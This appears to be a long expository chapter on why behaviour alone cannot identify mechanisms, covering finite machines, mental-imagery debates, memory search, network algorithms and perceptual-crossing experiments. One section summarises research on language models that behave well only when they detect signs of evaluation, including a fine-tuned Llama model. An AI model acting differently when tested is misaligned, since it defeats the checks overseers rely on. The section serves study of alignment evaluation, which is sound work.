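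Even a complete test identifies only the smallest machine with the observed behaviour, which Moore called the reduced form. He proved that this form is unique, apart from the names of the states, for machines that can get from any state to any other. The reduced form of machine B is machine A, because B's stores lead to the same outputs whether they hold 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, and the other two combinations are also equivalent to each other. Someone who tested machine B completely and looked for the simplest explanation would therefore describe machine A.

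The limit on the number of states has to come from outside the experiment, for example from knowing how the machine was made. The state of a continuous-time recurrent neural network varies smoothly, so there is no number of states to limit, but knowing the kind of network can also narrow down the possible mechanisms. In 1993, Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved that for a closely related family of networks, input-output behaviour determines the connections almost completely. Apart from special cases, two networks in this family can behave identically only if renumbering neurons or reversing signs turns one into the other.

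That result requires perfect measurements under every possible input, but it shows how much the list of candidate mechanisms matters. Someone who knew that Froese and Di Paolo's agent ran on a three-neuron network of this kind would have had little reason to consider a separate timer.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people picture things in their minds. Some held that people store images in a picture-like form, while others held that they store propositions, which are abstract statements about an object's parts and their arrangement. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right.

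He started from a point that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had also made, that a representation predicts nothing until someone specifies the processes that use it. Anderson divided these into three. An encoding process $E$ turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a process $T$ transforms one representation into another, and a decoding process $D$ turns a representation into a response. Suppose a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, and a function $f$ translates each representation in the first theory into its own counterpart in the second. Suppose also that $f^{-1}$ can translate them back. The rival theory can then use the processes

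$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

where the process on the right comes first. When we put them together, each translation cancels the one before it:

$$D^*T^*E^* = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE = DTE$$

Both theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. The rival theory has a corresponding series of internal steps, so it can also predict the same response times if each step takes as long as its counterpart.

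Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the letter was further from upright, which suggested that they were turning a mental picture. In Anderson's picture model, a grid of filled and empty squares rotates in small steps until it is upright, and is then compared with a stored grid. In his propositional model, a list of statements describes the letter's lines and their angles from its axis, and the letter's angle of orientation changes in small steps. Both models need more steps for a greater tilt. Anderson argued that assuming a number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming a picture rotates slowly.

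In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support these conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. Another was that propositional models deserve equal credibility because they can account for the data that support image models.

Machines A and B clarify the first objection. A's store can be worked out from B's two parities, because the last input was 1 exactly when the parities differ. B's parities can't be worked out from A's store, so no invertible function links the two machines' states. Hayes-Roth is right that Anderson's theorem does not cover such pairs. But A and B still produce the same outputs, so behaviour can fail to distinguish two theories even when no invertible function links their states.

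Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that a theory of the mind should do more than predict responses. It should specify a fixed set of basic operations and use them in every task, so that investigators can compare the steps and effort each model requires. This targets the timing, which is the weakest part of Anderson's argument. A mimic that literally translated its representation into a picture, rotated the picture and translated it back would have extra work to do at every step. Anderson answered that the mimic could perform each operation faster, or could often reach the same result by a simpler route, as in the letter example. That is plausible for one task, but less so if the speeds needed to mimic one experiment are wrong for the next.

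Anderson accepted that evidence other than behaviour could help, though he thought decisive evidence from the brain was possible in principle but unlikely. He saw simplicity as a reason to posit a single propositional code for everything, and efficiency as a reason to posit several. He compared the mind to the programming language INTERLISP, which has separate formats for lists, grids and strings because each suits different work. He concluded that such considerations might show how many codes people use but not what kind they are.

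### What response times can add

Research on memory search shows how far response times can narrow down the possible mechanisms. In 1966, Saul Sternberg reported that when people judged whether a test digit was on a short list they had memorised, each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. The obvious explanation was a serial search, which compares the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time.

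James Townsend showed that a parallel search, which makes all the comparisons at once, can produce the same times. Suppose the search has a fixed total capacity $v$, measured in comparisons completed per second. While $n$ comparisons are under way, each proceeds at a rate of $v/n$. If the completion times are random with these rates (exponentially distributed), then the next completion comes at a total rate of

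$$n \times \frac{v}{n} = v$$

The freed capacity then goes to the remaining $n-1$ comparisons, so the next completion also comes at rate $v$. A serial search that completes $v$ comparisons per second has the same gaps between completions. The two searches therefore have the same average time, $n/v$, and the same spread around it, so collecting more response times of this kind would never distinguish them.

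Townsend and his colleagues later developed tests that slow down individual comparisons. Suppose there are two comparisons, each taking 100 milliseconds for a clear digit and 200 for a blurred one, and the person must finish both before responding:

| Type of search | Both clear | One blurred | Both blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Parallel, separate capacities | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
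| Parallel, shared capacity | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |

In a serial search, each blurred digit adds the same delay. If the comparisons run in parallel with separate capacities, the second blurred digit adds no further delay, because the person is already waiting for the first. Equal delays can therefore rule out a parallel search with separate capacities, but a parallel search with shared capacity also produces them, because blurring one digit leaves less capacity for the other. The usual analysis assumes that blurring one digit does not affect the other's capacity.

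A further measurement could distinguish the two remaining mechanisms. If an experimenter could interrupt a search of two clear digits after 100 milliseconds, a serial search would have finished one comparison and not started the other, whereas a shared-capacity search would be halfway through both. Each new measure removes some candidates, but an investigator must show that the remaining ones would give different results before concluding that only one is left.

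### One recording from inside a network

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed a pair of systems, one with feedback and one without, that is more demanding than machines A and B. They also calculated how many trials an experimenter would need to tell the two systems apart.

Both systems have four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. Because of noise, the four units follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. In the feed-forward chain, the first unit is equally likely to be on or off, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit of either system as the input and, two steps later, reads the output from the first unit of the network or the third unit of the chain.

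The two systems behave alike because of how signals combine in the recurrent network. The output depends on the other three units one step earlier, each of which had read the input and two other units. The input therefore enters the sum three times, which has the same effect on whether the sum is odd or even as entering once. Each of the other starting states enters twice and cancels out, leaving only the input and the noise.

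If a unit is right with probability $p$, the quantity $2p - 1$ measures how much better it is than a coin toss, and these quantities multiply when noisy steps combine. For the network, the product is

$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.155$$

The two links of the chain give $0.394 \times 0.394$, which is also 0.155. The output therefore matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time in both systems, whatever state the other units start in.

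He and colleagues compared the systems on φ (phi), a measure of integration from integrated information theory, which is disputed and identifies consciousness with this kind of integration. Roughly, φ measures how much more the current state of the whole system determines about its past and future than it would if some connections were cut. The calculation covers every permitted way of cutting the system (150 for four units), replacing the signals through the cut connections with noise. It then selects the cut that makes the least difference per connection, and φ is the total difference that cut makes, up to a fixed cap.

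In the recurrent network, this cut isolates the least reliable unit from its three inputs. All four units update correctly together with a probability of 0.44. After the cut, the isolated unit is right half the time instead of 78 per cent of the time, which divides that probability by 1.56. The loss is

$$\varphi = 0.44 \times \log_2 1.56 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

The chain has a φ of exactly 0, because its first unit has no inputs and cutting connections into it changes nothing. No number of these input-output trials can show which value is correct. Recording the second unit at the intermediate step can, because it then depends on three units in the network but only one in the chain. If the experimenter sets all the starting states, the evidence favours the network by about 20 to 1 after 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Recording all four units reduces this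 to about four trials.

The number depends on how well each trial separates the true mechanism from its rivals. He and colleagues define the information distance $D^*$ as the expected evidence per trial, under the best experimental design, against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. To establish a claim with a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly accepting it, an experimenter needs on average at least

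$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, as it is for the input-output trials, more data of the same kind will not help.

The systems behave identically only at a delay of two steps. Their behaviour differs if the experimenter reads the first unit of the network and the corresponding unit of the chain after one step or three. This weakens the example as evidence about behaviour in general, since more varied tests would distinguish the two. But He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart for any delay the experimenter chooses. The counterpart has a separate copy of all the units for each time step, with each copy connected to the next. An observer limited to that delay cannot tell whether the original has feedback. However, the counterpart needs more units for longer delays, so a limit on size could rule it out, as with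 Moore's machines.

### Trained networks that reach the same answers

Researchers have deliberately constructed pairs of systems with the same behaviour and different mechanisms, but training can also produce such systems. In one study, researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 gave the right answers for all 64 possible sequences, so their answers to sequences of that length cannot distinguish them. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, by replacing the activity of some units with activity from another sequence. Two units were enough in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

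Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face on which 8 + 6 = 2, shows more clearly how two procedures can differ. Researchers had found that some trained networks represent numbers as points on a circle and add their angles, a procedure called the clock algorithm. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, the position of 2.

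*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another procedure, the pizza algorithm, in networks with a similar structure. This algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, which is half of 420. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from the line. The networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms as the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the operation that combines information from different inputs. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

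The midpoint has a weakness that leaves a trace in the output. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. More generally, for numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle with angle $w$ between neighbouring numbers, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|$$

A pizza network's signal for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the network has to combine circles with different spacings, some of which give a strong signal where others give a weak one. An ideal clock network's signal does not depend on this distance. An observer can often tell the two algorithms apart from the numerical score the network gives each answer, but not from the final answers alone. Whether behaviour can distinguish the algorithms therefore depends on whether it includes the scores.

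Researchers have since questioned how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both implement an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining its remainders after several divisions. Its evidence includes one of the original pizza networks, trained on a clock with 59 numbers. The responses of one group of neurons in that network repeat 15 times around the clock, or about every four numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and four below. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together pick out one of them. The same pattern appears in clock networks.

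At the lower level, the networks still combine their two inputs differently, and their scores can reveal the difference. Whether they share a mechanism depends on whether the investigator wants to explain how a network combines its inputs or how it arrives at a single answer.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared evolved networks with gradient-trained ones in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it at every point draws a picture. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the program mutated and combined the networks that drew them. One of these networks drew a skull, although nobody had set out to evolve one. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network of the same structure to draw the same skull.

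The two networks draw matching pictures but differ inside. In the evolved network, the researchers could interpret many neurons' activity patterns, and changing single weights altered recognisable features, such as opening the mouth or closing an eye. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the skull in ways that did not correspond to its parts. The picture is each network's complete behaviour over the area it draws, so inspecting the picture more carefully would not have revealed this difference.

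It is less clear that evolution caused the difference. Visitors to Picbreeder chose whatever looked interesting over many generations, whereas gradient descent was used to match one fixed picture. How people reached the skull may matter as much as the algorithm, and a population evolved directly towards that picture might not have the same tidy structure.

### Testing whether a language model is aligned

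Developers often judge a language model's alignment, or whether it will act as they intend, by testing its responses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether passing such tests could ever show that a model is aligned in all situations, including those nobody has tested. His theorem gives three conditions under which it could not:

- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
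- The possible models include some that can respond to signs that a test is under way.
- At least two of the possible models behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

If two models give every response with the same probability in every tested interaction, they produce any set of test results with the same probability, so no rule for judging those results can tell the models apart better than chance.

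The third condition contains most of the conclusion. If two models agree on the tests and differ elsewhere, the tests cannot separate them, whether or not either model can recognise a test. The theorem is therefore the same point as Moore's machine with a counter. How much it matters in practice depends on whether such pairs of models are realistic. Searching through all possible inputs is certainly unrealistic, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about $10^{47}$ prompts that are only ten pieces long.

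The problem is worse when an agent responds to signs of testing, because repeating a test does not make up for the difference between testing and use. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an imaginary agent that crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, and the agent takes the safe path whenever it detects enough of them. In use, the guardrails are there only half the time, and without them the agent takes a dangerous shortcut. A few test layouts without guardrails would expose this fault, which another thousand with guardrails would miss.

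He also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to create a real example. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intention indirectly. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often developers produce one by accident.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble normal use. Let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the signals available to the model, $Z$, carry about whether it is in a test or in use, $R$. If the two situations are equally common, Santos-Grueiro shows that

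$$V \leq \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action or group of actions between testing and use, and the information is in natural units (nats). If the signals carry 0.005 nats, no such probability can differ by more than 0.1. This limits how much a model's overall behaviour can change, but it still allows rare failures. A harmful action that never occurs in tests and occurs once in a thousand cases in use is well within that limit.

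Under Santos-Grueiro's argument, behavioural tests can still expose failures and measure how reliably a model behaves under tested conditions. To judge how the model is likely to behave elsewhere, evaluators need other evidence, such as knowledge of its training or internal workings.

### What behaviour can establish

A failed prediction can refute a mechanism, as it did the timer circuit. Anderson pointed out that it also rules out every other model that makes the same prediction. Ruling out a picture model of letter rotation, for example, would also rule out the propositional model that mimics it. Experiments are therefore still useful when mechanisms are equivalent, but if one model passes every test, its equivalents do too, and the results don't distinguish between them.

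Behaviour can also set a minimum for how much memory a system has. If two histories lead to different responses to the same later inputs, the system must be in different states after them, unless the difference is due to chance. If an experimenter finds $k$ histories and can tell every pair apart in this way, the system must have at least $k$ states, or $\log_2 k$ bits of memory. Machine A's response to a 0 depends on whether the previous input was a 0 or a 1, so it needs at least one bit. The test gives the same minimum for machine B, which stores two bits. Behaviour can therefore show that a proposed mechanism has too little memory, but not that it has too much.

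For an agent on a ring, the memory need not be in its network. If the agent stops to the left of one object and to the right of another, its position carries a trace of which object it met. Its partner's position and network can carry traces as well. In a closed loop, the minimum memory applies to the whole coupled system. To show that the network holds the memory, the experimenter has to control the agent's input directly, so that two different histories are followed by exactly the same input.

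Finally, behaviour can show that a response is sensitive to a variable. If changing only one feature of the stimulus reliably changes what the agent does, information about that feature must reach the parts that control its movement. Beer's agent is sensitive to width in this sense. But a lack of sensitivity in behaviour doesn't show that the agent holds no information about a variable. Although Machine B's stored parity depends on every input it has ever received, its output depends only on the last two, so tests of its behaviour would show no sensitivity to anything earlier.

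## Testing whether coordination depends on the partner's responses

A pair's behaviour can fit even more explanations than a single agent's. If two people nod in time, both may be hearing the same music, one may be copying the other, or each may be adjusting to the other. An observer who only records the nods cannot tell which explanation is right. An experimenter can narrow down the explanations by removing the suspected cue, replacing one partner with a recording of its earlier movements, or exchanging the agents' sensory inputs so that each receives what the other's sensors pick up.

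| Explanation | Remove the cue | Replace one partner with a recording | Exchange the sensory inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cue | Coordination stops | It continues if the recording is in time with the cue | It continues if the cue reaches both agents alike |
| One agent follows the other | It continues | It continues if the leader is the recording, and stops if the follower is | It stops, unless both agents sense the same thing |
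| Mutual adjustment | It continues | It stops, whichever partner is the recording | It stops, unless both agents sense the same thing |

Only replaying a recording of the partner can distinguish following from mutual adjustment, and the replay trial must differ slightly from the original. In a noise-free simulation, a live agent that starts from the same state and meets a recording of the same partner gets exactly the same input as before, so it makes the same movements. The pair would look perfectly coordinated even though the recorded partner cannot respond. If the live agent starts from a different state, or noise disturbs it, the trial shows whether the pair needs the partner's responses to correct small deviations.

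### Infants and their mothers

The best-known playback test is Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen's 1985 experiment, in which two-month-old infants interacted with their mothers over a live two-way video link. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the interaction, the infants became distressed or withdrew. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) report in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction* that Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues confirmed in a more rigorous 1999 study that infants are sensitive to this difference.

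The recording kept the mother's face, voice and expressions, and lacked only her responses to what the infant was doing at that moment. The infants' reaction therefore counts against the idea that they were simply enjoying or following an expressive face. It does not show how the missing responses upset them. György Gergely and John Watson proposed that infants have an innate module for detecting social contingency, the dependence of a partner's actions on one's own. But an infant without such a module might also get upset from trying and failing to interact.

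### Evolved agents that need a live partner

Hiroyuki Iizuka and Ezequiel Di Paolo built a simulated version of the experiment in 2007. Their agents evolved to stay with a live partner and move away from a recording, and the analysis suggested that the interaction itself helped them do this. But the score rewarded them for moving away from recordings, so the result might not apply to agents that evolved only to coordinate.

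Froese and Di Paolo removed that reward. Their two agents move along an endless line, and each has one sensor that turns on when they overlap. The score depends only on how far from the start the agents last cross, so they have to find each other, settle on a direction and travel together. As on the ring, the agents face opposite ways and have identical networks, here with three neurons. At each time step, each sensor has a 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong reading.

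In 150 live trials from one starting position, the best pair averaged a score of 268, which means their last crossing was about 2,680 units from the start. Froese and Di Paolo then recorded one agent's movements in the best of these trials and ran the other agent with the recording 150 times. The live agent had the same starting position and internal state as before, and only the noise differed. The average score fell to 19. Recordings from the other trials gave the same result.

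The live agent first lines up with the recording as it would with a live partner. A live partner moves away slightly at each contact, but the recording does not, so the two get closer and touch more often. The extra contact slows the live agent until it falls behind and heads in the opposite direction. This is evidence against one-way following, whether the live agent leads or follows. A follower would have kept up with the recording, and a leader that ignored its partner would have carried on as before.

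Froese and Di Paolo found the failure surprising because the agent coped well with noise. With a live partner, performance approached zero only when the sensor was wrong almost half the time. But a responsive partner can correct an agent's errors, so tests with a live partner show how robust the pair is, not how robust the agent is alone. Froese and Di Paolo's model shows that coordination can break down with a recording even if no mechanism for recognising recordings has evolved. They do not claim that infants work this way or that infants cannot detect contingency.

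### Ghost partners

Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, used recordings to ask whether interaction changes activity inside an agent. Their agents move around an open plane, emit sounds and hear each other through two sensors. Each has two connected neurons between its sensors and motors. Evolution rewarded varied neural activity rather than any behaviour. The measure divides the neurons' possible outputs into $N$ equal boxes and finds the proportion of time $p_i$ that the activity spends in each:

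$$\hat{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

This normalised entropy is 0 if the activity never leaves one box and 1 if it spreads evenly over all the boxes. A high value means the activity is varied, but not necessarily useful.

Over 100 evolutionary runs, interacting agents reached higher entropy than agents that evolved alone. They did so by moving towards and away from each other, although the score did not require them to interact. In one pair, the entropies were 0.7568 and 0.8763. When Candadai and colleagues replaced one of these agents with a "ghost", which replayed its movements from an earlier trial, the live agent's entropy dropped to 0.4712. Most of the other agents also lost entropy with a ghost. This suggests that the partner's responses mattered, not just the complexity of its sounds.

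However, these agents had evolved with responsive partners, so the ghost was unfamiliar as well as unresponsive. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020), in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*, separated these two factors by evolving some agents with a ghost from the start. They also gave every agent a third neuron, because a two-neuron network cannot produce chaotic activity without a varying input. The agents that evolved with a ghost had higher neural entropy than the interacting pairs. An unresponsive partner can therefore provide enough stimulation for varied neural activity if the agent has had a chance to adapt to it. These agents heard the same recordings in every generation, so they may have adapted to those particular recordings.

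Agents paired with a ghost, a partner that did not respond to them, moved in less varied ways than interacting agents, which left some support for the original claim. That finding depends on how one measures variety. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues measured it by the unpredictability of the agent's heading, after an earlier measure based on pictures of its path had given inconsistent results. They found no significant difference between live and ghost partners in how closely the two agents' paths matched, so an observer who measured only synchrony could have missed whether the partner was responding.

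### People on the ring

In the human study that introduced perceptual crossing, the shadow serves as a continuous playback test because it copies the partner's movements but cannot respond. Ten pairs of blindfolded people sat in separate rooms and clicked a mouse when they thought they had met each other. According to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, they had three five-minute sessions.

Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, give the results. They attributed each click to the source of the contacts in the previous two seconds:

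| | Partner | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

People clicked almost three times as often for the partner as for the shadow, but they also touched the partner about 3.5 times as often. They clicked slightly less per contact with the partner, by a factor of 0.83, so the difference in contacts accounts for the whole difference in clicks (3.5 × 0.83 ≈ 2.9). Their success against the shadow therefore came from where they spent their time, and is not good evidence that they could tell it from the partner. They could, however, recognise the fixed object individually. They touched the partner only 1.6 times as often as the fixed object, but each contact with the partner was nearly four times as likely to lead to a click.

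Participants spent more time with the partner than with the partner's shadow because people tend to turn back after touching something. If two participants meet, both feel the contact and turn back, so they meet again. If one participant touches the other's shadow, only that participant turns back. The other feels nothing and keeps searching, so the shadow moves away. Mutual contact therefore usually lasts longer than contact with the shadow, even if neither person can tell which is which.

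The explanation also predicts when people will make mistakes. Lenay and Stewart found that participants were likely to click after many contacts with something they could not locate in one fixed place. If the partner moves back and forth over another object, the shadow moves back and forth too, and a person near it can easily mistake it for the partner.

Agents that turn back towards contacts do not always come to prefer their partner. Fernando and colleagues rewarded some learned agents only for curiosity, meaning for finding outcomes they had failed to predict. These agents returned to objects for repeated contacts but did not prefer each other overall, because they could also find surprises elsewhere. How an agent moves after a contact and how long it keeps returning determine whether mutual contact becomes more stable than the alternatives.

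The human figures do not prove that individuals had no information about the shadow. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the percentages varied widely. The partner may also move differently during mutual contact than when it is searching and its shadow drifts past. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* suggests that such differences may have helped people to click accurately, although players in earlier studies could not use them consciously. *A Minimal Turing Test* describes another version, in which people heard a sound at each contact and judged whether they had met a person or a computer. They could not consciously tell a human partner from a shadow, but the chance of another contact within half a second depended on which of the two they had met.

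Lenay and Stewart also tested whether individuals could learn the difference if each object had its own sound. Twenty participants had to match three sounds (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell) to the partner, the moving object and the fixed object. The pairings changed between sessions. In the first session, 65 per cent identified the partner correctly, and in the last two, 85 per cent did. In those last two sessions the moving object followed a recording of the partner, so people could distinguish a live partner from a recording when the sounds helped them keep track of the objects. The sessions with recordings always came after those with an attached shadow, so practice prevents a fair comparison between the two. The result still shows that failure in the original task was partly due to every object feeling the same.

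In the recent *Perceptual Crossing Experiment (PCE)*, researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) also record electrical brain activity from both participants while they interact. If the two recordings rise and fall together, the same three explanations will apply to them as to the movements.

### Exchanging the agents' inputs

In their later study of three-neuron agents on the ring, where they rejected the timer circuit, Froese and Di Paolo also tested whether each agent depended on its own sensory input. They connected each agent's sensor to the other agent's network, so each agent still controlled its own position but sensed only what its partner touched. The average score over all starting positions stayed at 0.87, but the worst score fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

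Froese and Di Paolo conclude that mutual interaction can organise the agents' behaviour even without the normal link between an agent's movements and sensations. The test is weaker than it looks, because two agents that meet both receive a touch signal at the same time. Froese and Di Paolo acknowledge that exchanging identical signals changes nothing, so each agent's movements remain linked to its inputs during the contact to be explained.

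The exchange affects encounters with other objects, often making them easier. In one trial, an agent passed over its fixed object without feeling it. Its partner felt the contact instead, turned back, found nothing and moved on. An agent can hardly get stuck at an object it can't feel, unless its partner happens to touch something at the right moments. The unchanged average shows that the pair can manage without each agent feeling its own contacts with fixed objects, but it doesn't show whether the agents adjust to each other or one follows the other.

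### Agents that evolved to seek the shadow

Froese and Di Paolo then rewarded agents for staying close to the partner's shadow, a goal that conflicts with mutual contact. Both shadows lie on the same side of their owners, so the two agents can never be on each other's shadows at once. An agent on its partner's shadow also has to keep up with a partner that cannot feel it and is still searching.

Several attempts to evolve such agents from scratch failed, so Froese and Di Paolo started from the best agent for the original task and evolved it for almost 5,000 more generations. The new agents moved on from a fixed object after one contact instead of three, and sometimes followed the shadow. In one trial, an agent stayed with its partner's shadow for about 3,000 time steps. The partner sensed no contact and sped up as it searched, and the two ended up in mutual contact again. Froese and Di Paolo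 see this as an interaction that sustains itself against the aims of the individuals.

The behaviour supports the point about stability, since the partner's lack of response breaks up the contact with the shadow. It is less convincing as a conflict of aims. An agent that stayed with its partner would be exactly 48 units from its target, the shadow, and would still score 0.84 on the usual scale, so selection against mutual contact was only modest. The population also descended from agents that had evolved to seek mutual contact. A stronger test would penalise contact with the partner in a population without that history.

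### Whether the interaction is part of the mechanism

Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argued in 2007 that social interaction can become autonomous and shape the people in it. Their approach, enactivism, treats understanding as something agents do with their surroundings and each other. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher later asked whether interaction can constitute social cognition, that is, be part of it rather than only affect it.

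Many researchers accept that interaction matters but think the mechanism is inside individuals, a view Candadai and colleagues call "moderate individualism". On this view, a partner supplies information, affects a person or prompts a more social way of thinking, but the thinking happens in each person's head. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger claim is contentious, and cite the philosopher Mitchell Herschbach, who proposed a mechanistic alternative to enactivism in 2012.

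Some of the disagreement is about facts. People did not click more per contact for the partner than for the shadow, which is evidence against an individual detector that works on a single contact. Froese and Di Paolo's agent failed to coordinate with a recording, which suggests that coordination needs more than a complex stimulus. Both results are evidence against explanations based only on what one agent can do alone. The agents that evolved with ghosts are evidence against the opposite extreme, the claim that varied neural activity requires a responsive partner. People's success with distinct sounds shows that individuals can come to recognise the partner themselves, even though at first only the pair could achieve this.

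One of Froese and Di Paolo's arguments does not show that social interaction has a special role in the mechanism. They correctly point out that an agent alone on an empty ring would move in one direction for ever, because only contact switches its network from one pattern of change to another. But contact with a fixed object also causes the switch, so if everything that switches the network is part of the mechanism, the fixed object is part of it too.

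The remaining disagreement is about where to draw the boundary of the mechanism. Suppose an experimenter records the touch signal from a successful trial and feeds it into one agent's network, without noise or a partner. The network goes through the same states and produces the same movements. An individualist can say that the mechanism is the network and the signal is its input. An enactivist can reply that the partner's responses produced the signal, and that only those responses could have kept it appropriate after a small disturbance. Both descriptions fit the experiment and predict the same results for changes to the network, the signal or the partner, so no test of this kind will decide between them.

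Whether an explanation must include the partner often depends on what is being explained. The network's state and its input are enough to explain why a motor neuron switched off at a particular moment. Explaining why the pair on the endless line stayed together despite the noise requires including how each agent responds to the other, because they separated when a recording replaced one of them. The human clicks need both kinds of explanation, because the number of contacts with the partner depends on how two people move, while the chance of a click after a contact depends on how one person judges it.

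This does not settle whether interaction is part of someone's experience of another person. *The Feeling Is Mutual* reports that how clearly people perceived their partner was associated with mutual recognition, but not with one-sided recognition. Enactivists would expect this, but so would an individualist who thinks that a long, steady exchange gives both people better evidence. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters would have to give one person the same contacts with and without a partner who responds. The small deviations that make a live partner necessary also make those contacts hard to match.

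## Tracing information through agent, body and environment

Replacing a live partner with a recording can show that an agent needs its partner's responses, but not what happens to a touch signal inside the agent's network. Researchers can follow the signal with measures from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for communication over noisy channels. The same measures work for a neuron's output, an agent's position and the size of an object, so the analysis can extend beyond the network to the body and environment.

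### Measuring information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable $S$ takes each value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely object sizes has an entropy of 3 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

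$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S|R)$$

Here $H(S|R)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $R$. Suppose $S$ is the size of an object and $R$ is a neuron that switches on only for the largest of the eight sizes. The mutual information is 0.54 bits, but that is an average over very unequal cases. Researchers therefore also calculate the information about a specific stimulus:

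$$I(S{=}s;R) = \sum_r p(r|s)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(s)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(s|r)}\right]$$

The neuron provides 3 bits about the largest size, because only that size is possible when it is on. It provides 0.19 bits about each of the other sizes, because seven of the eight sizes are still possible when it is off.

Mutual information has no direction, since $R$ tells us as much about $S$ as $S$ does about $R$. In 2000 Thomas Schreiber proposed transfer entropy, which uses the order of events. It measures how much the present state of one process, $X$, helps to predict the next state of another, $Y$, for someone who already knows $Y$'s present state:

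$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}|Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}|Y_t, X_t)$$

Researchers can include more of either process's past if one step is not enough.

### Three ways to get one bit

Three simple systems show what transfer entropy does and does not measure. In each, $X$ is a fair random bit at every step.

- **Copying.** $Y$'s next state is a copy of $X$'s present state. $Y$'s own present state is an older random bit, so it is no help in predicting the next one. Knowing $X$ removes the whole bit of uncertainty, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit.
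- **XOR.** $Y$'s next state is 1 if the present states of $X$ and $Y$ differ, and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only $X$ has no idea what $Y$ will do next, because $Y$'s present state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of someone who knows only $Y$. Someone who knows both can predict perfectly, so the transfer entropy is again 1 bit.
- **Hidden source.** A third process, $Z$, produces the random bits. $X$ copies each bit one step later and $Y$ copies it two steps later. $X$'s present state always matches $Y$'s next state, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit, although $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

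Recordings of $X$ and $Y$ have exactly the same statistics under copying as with a hidden source, so no calculation from those recordings can separate them. An experimenter who sets $X$ by hand can. In 2008 Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure of information flow that uses the probabilities such an experimenter would find:

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y|do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y|do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y|do(x'))}$$

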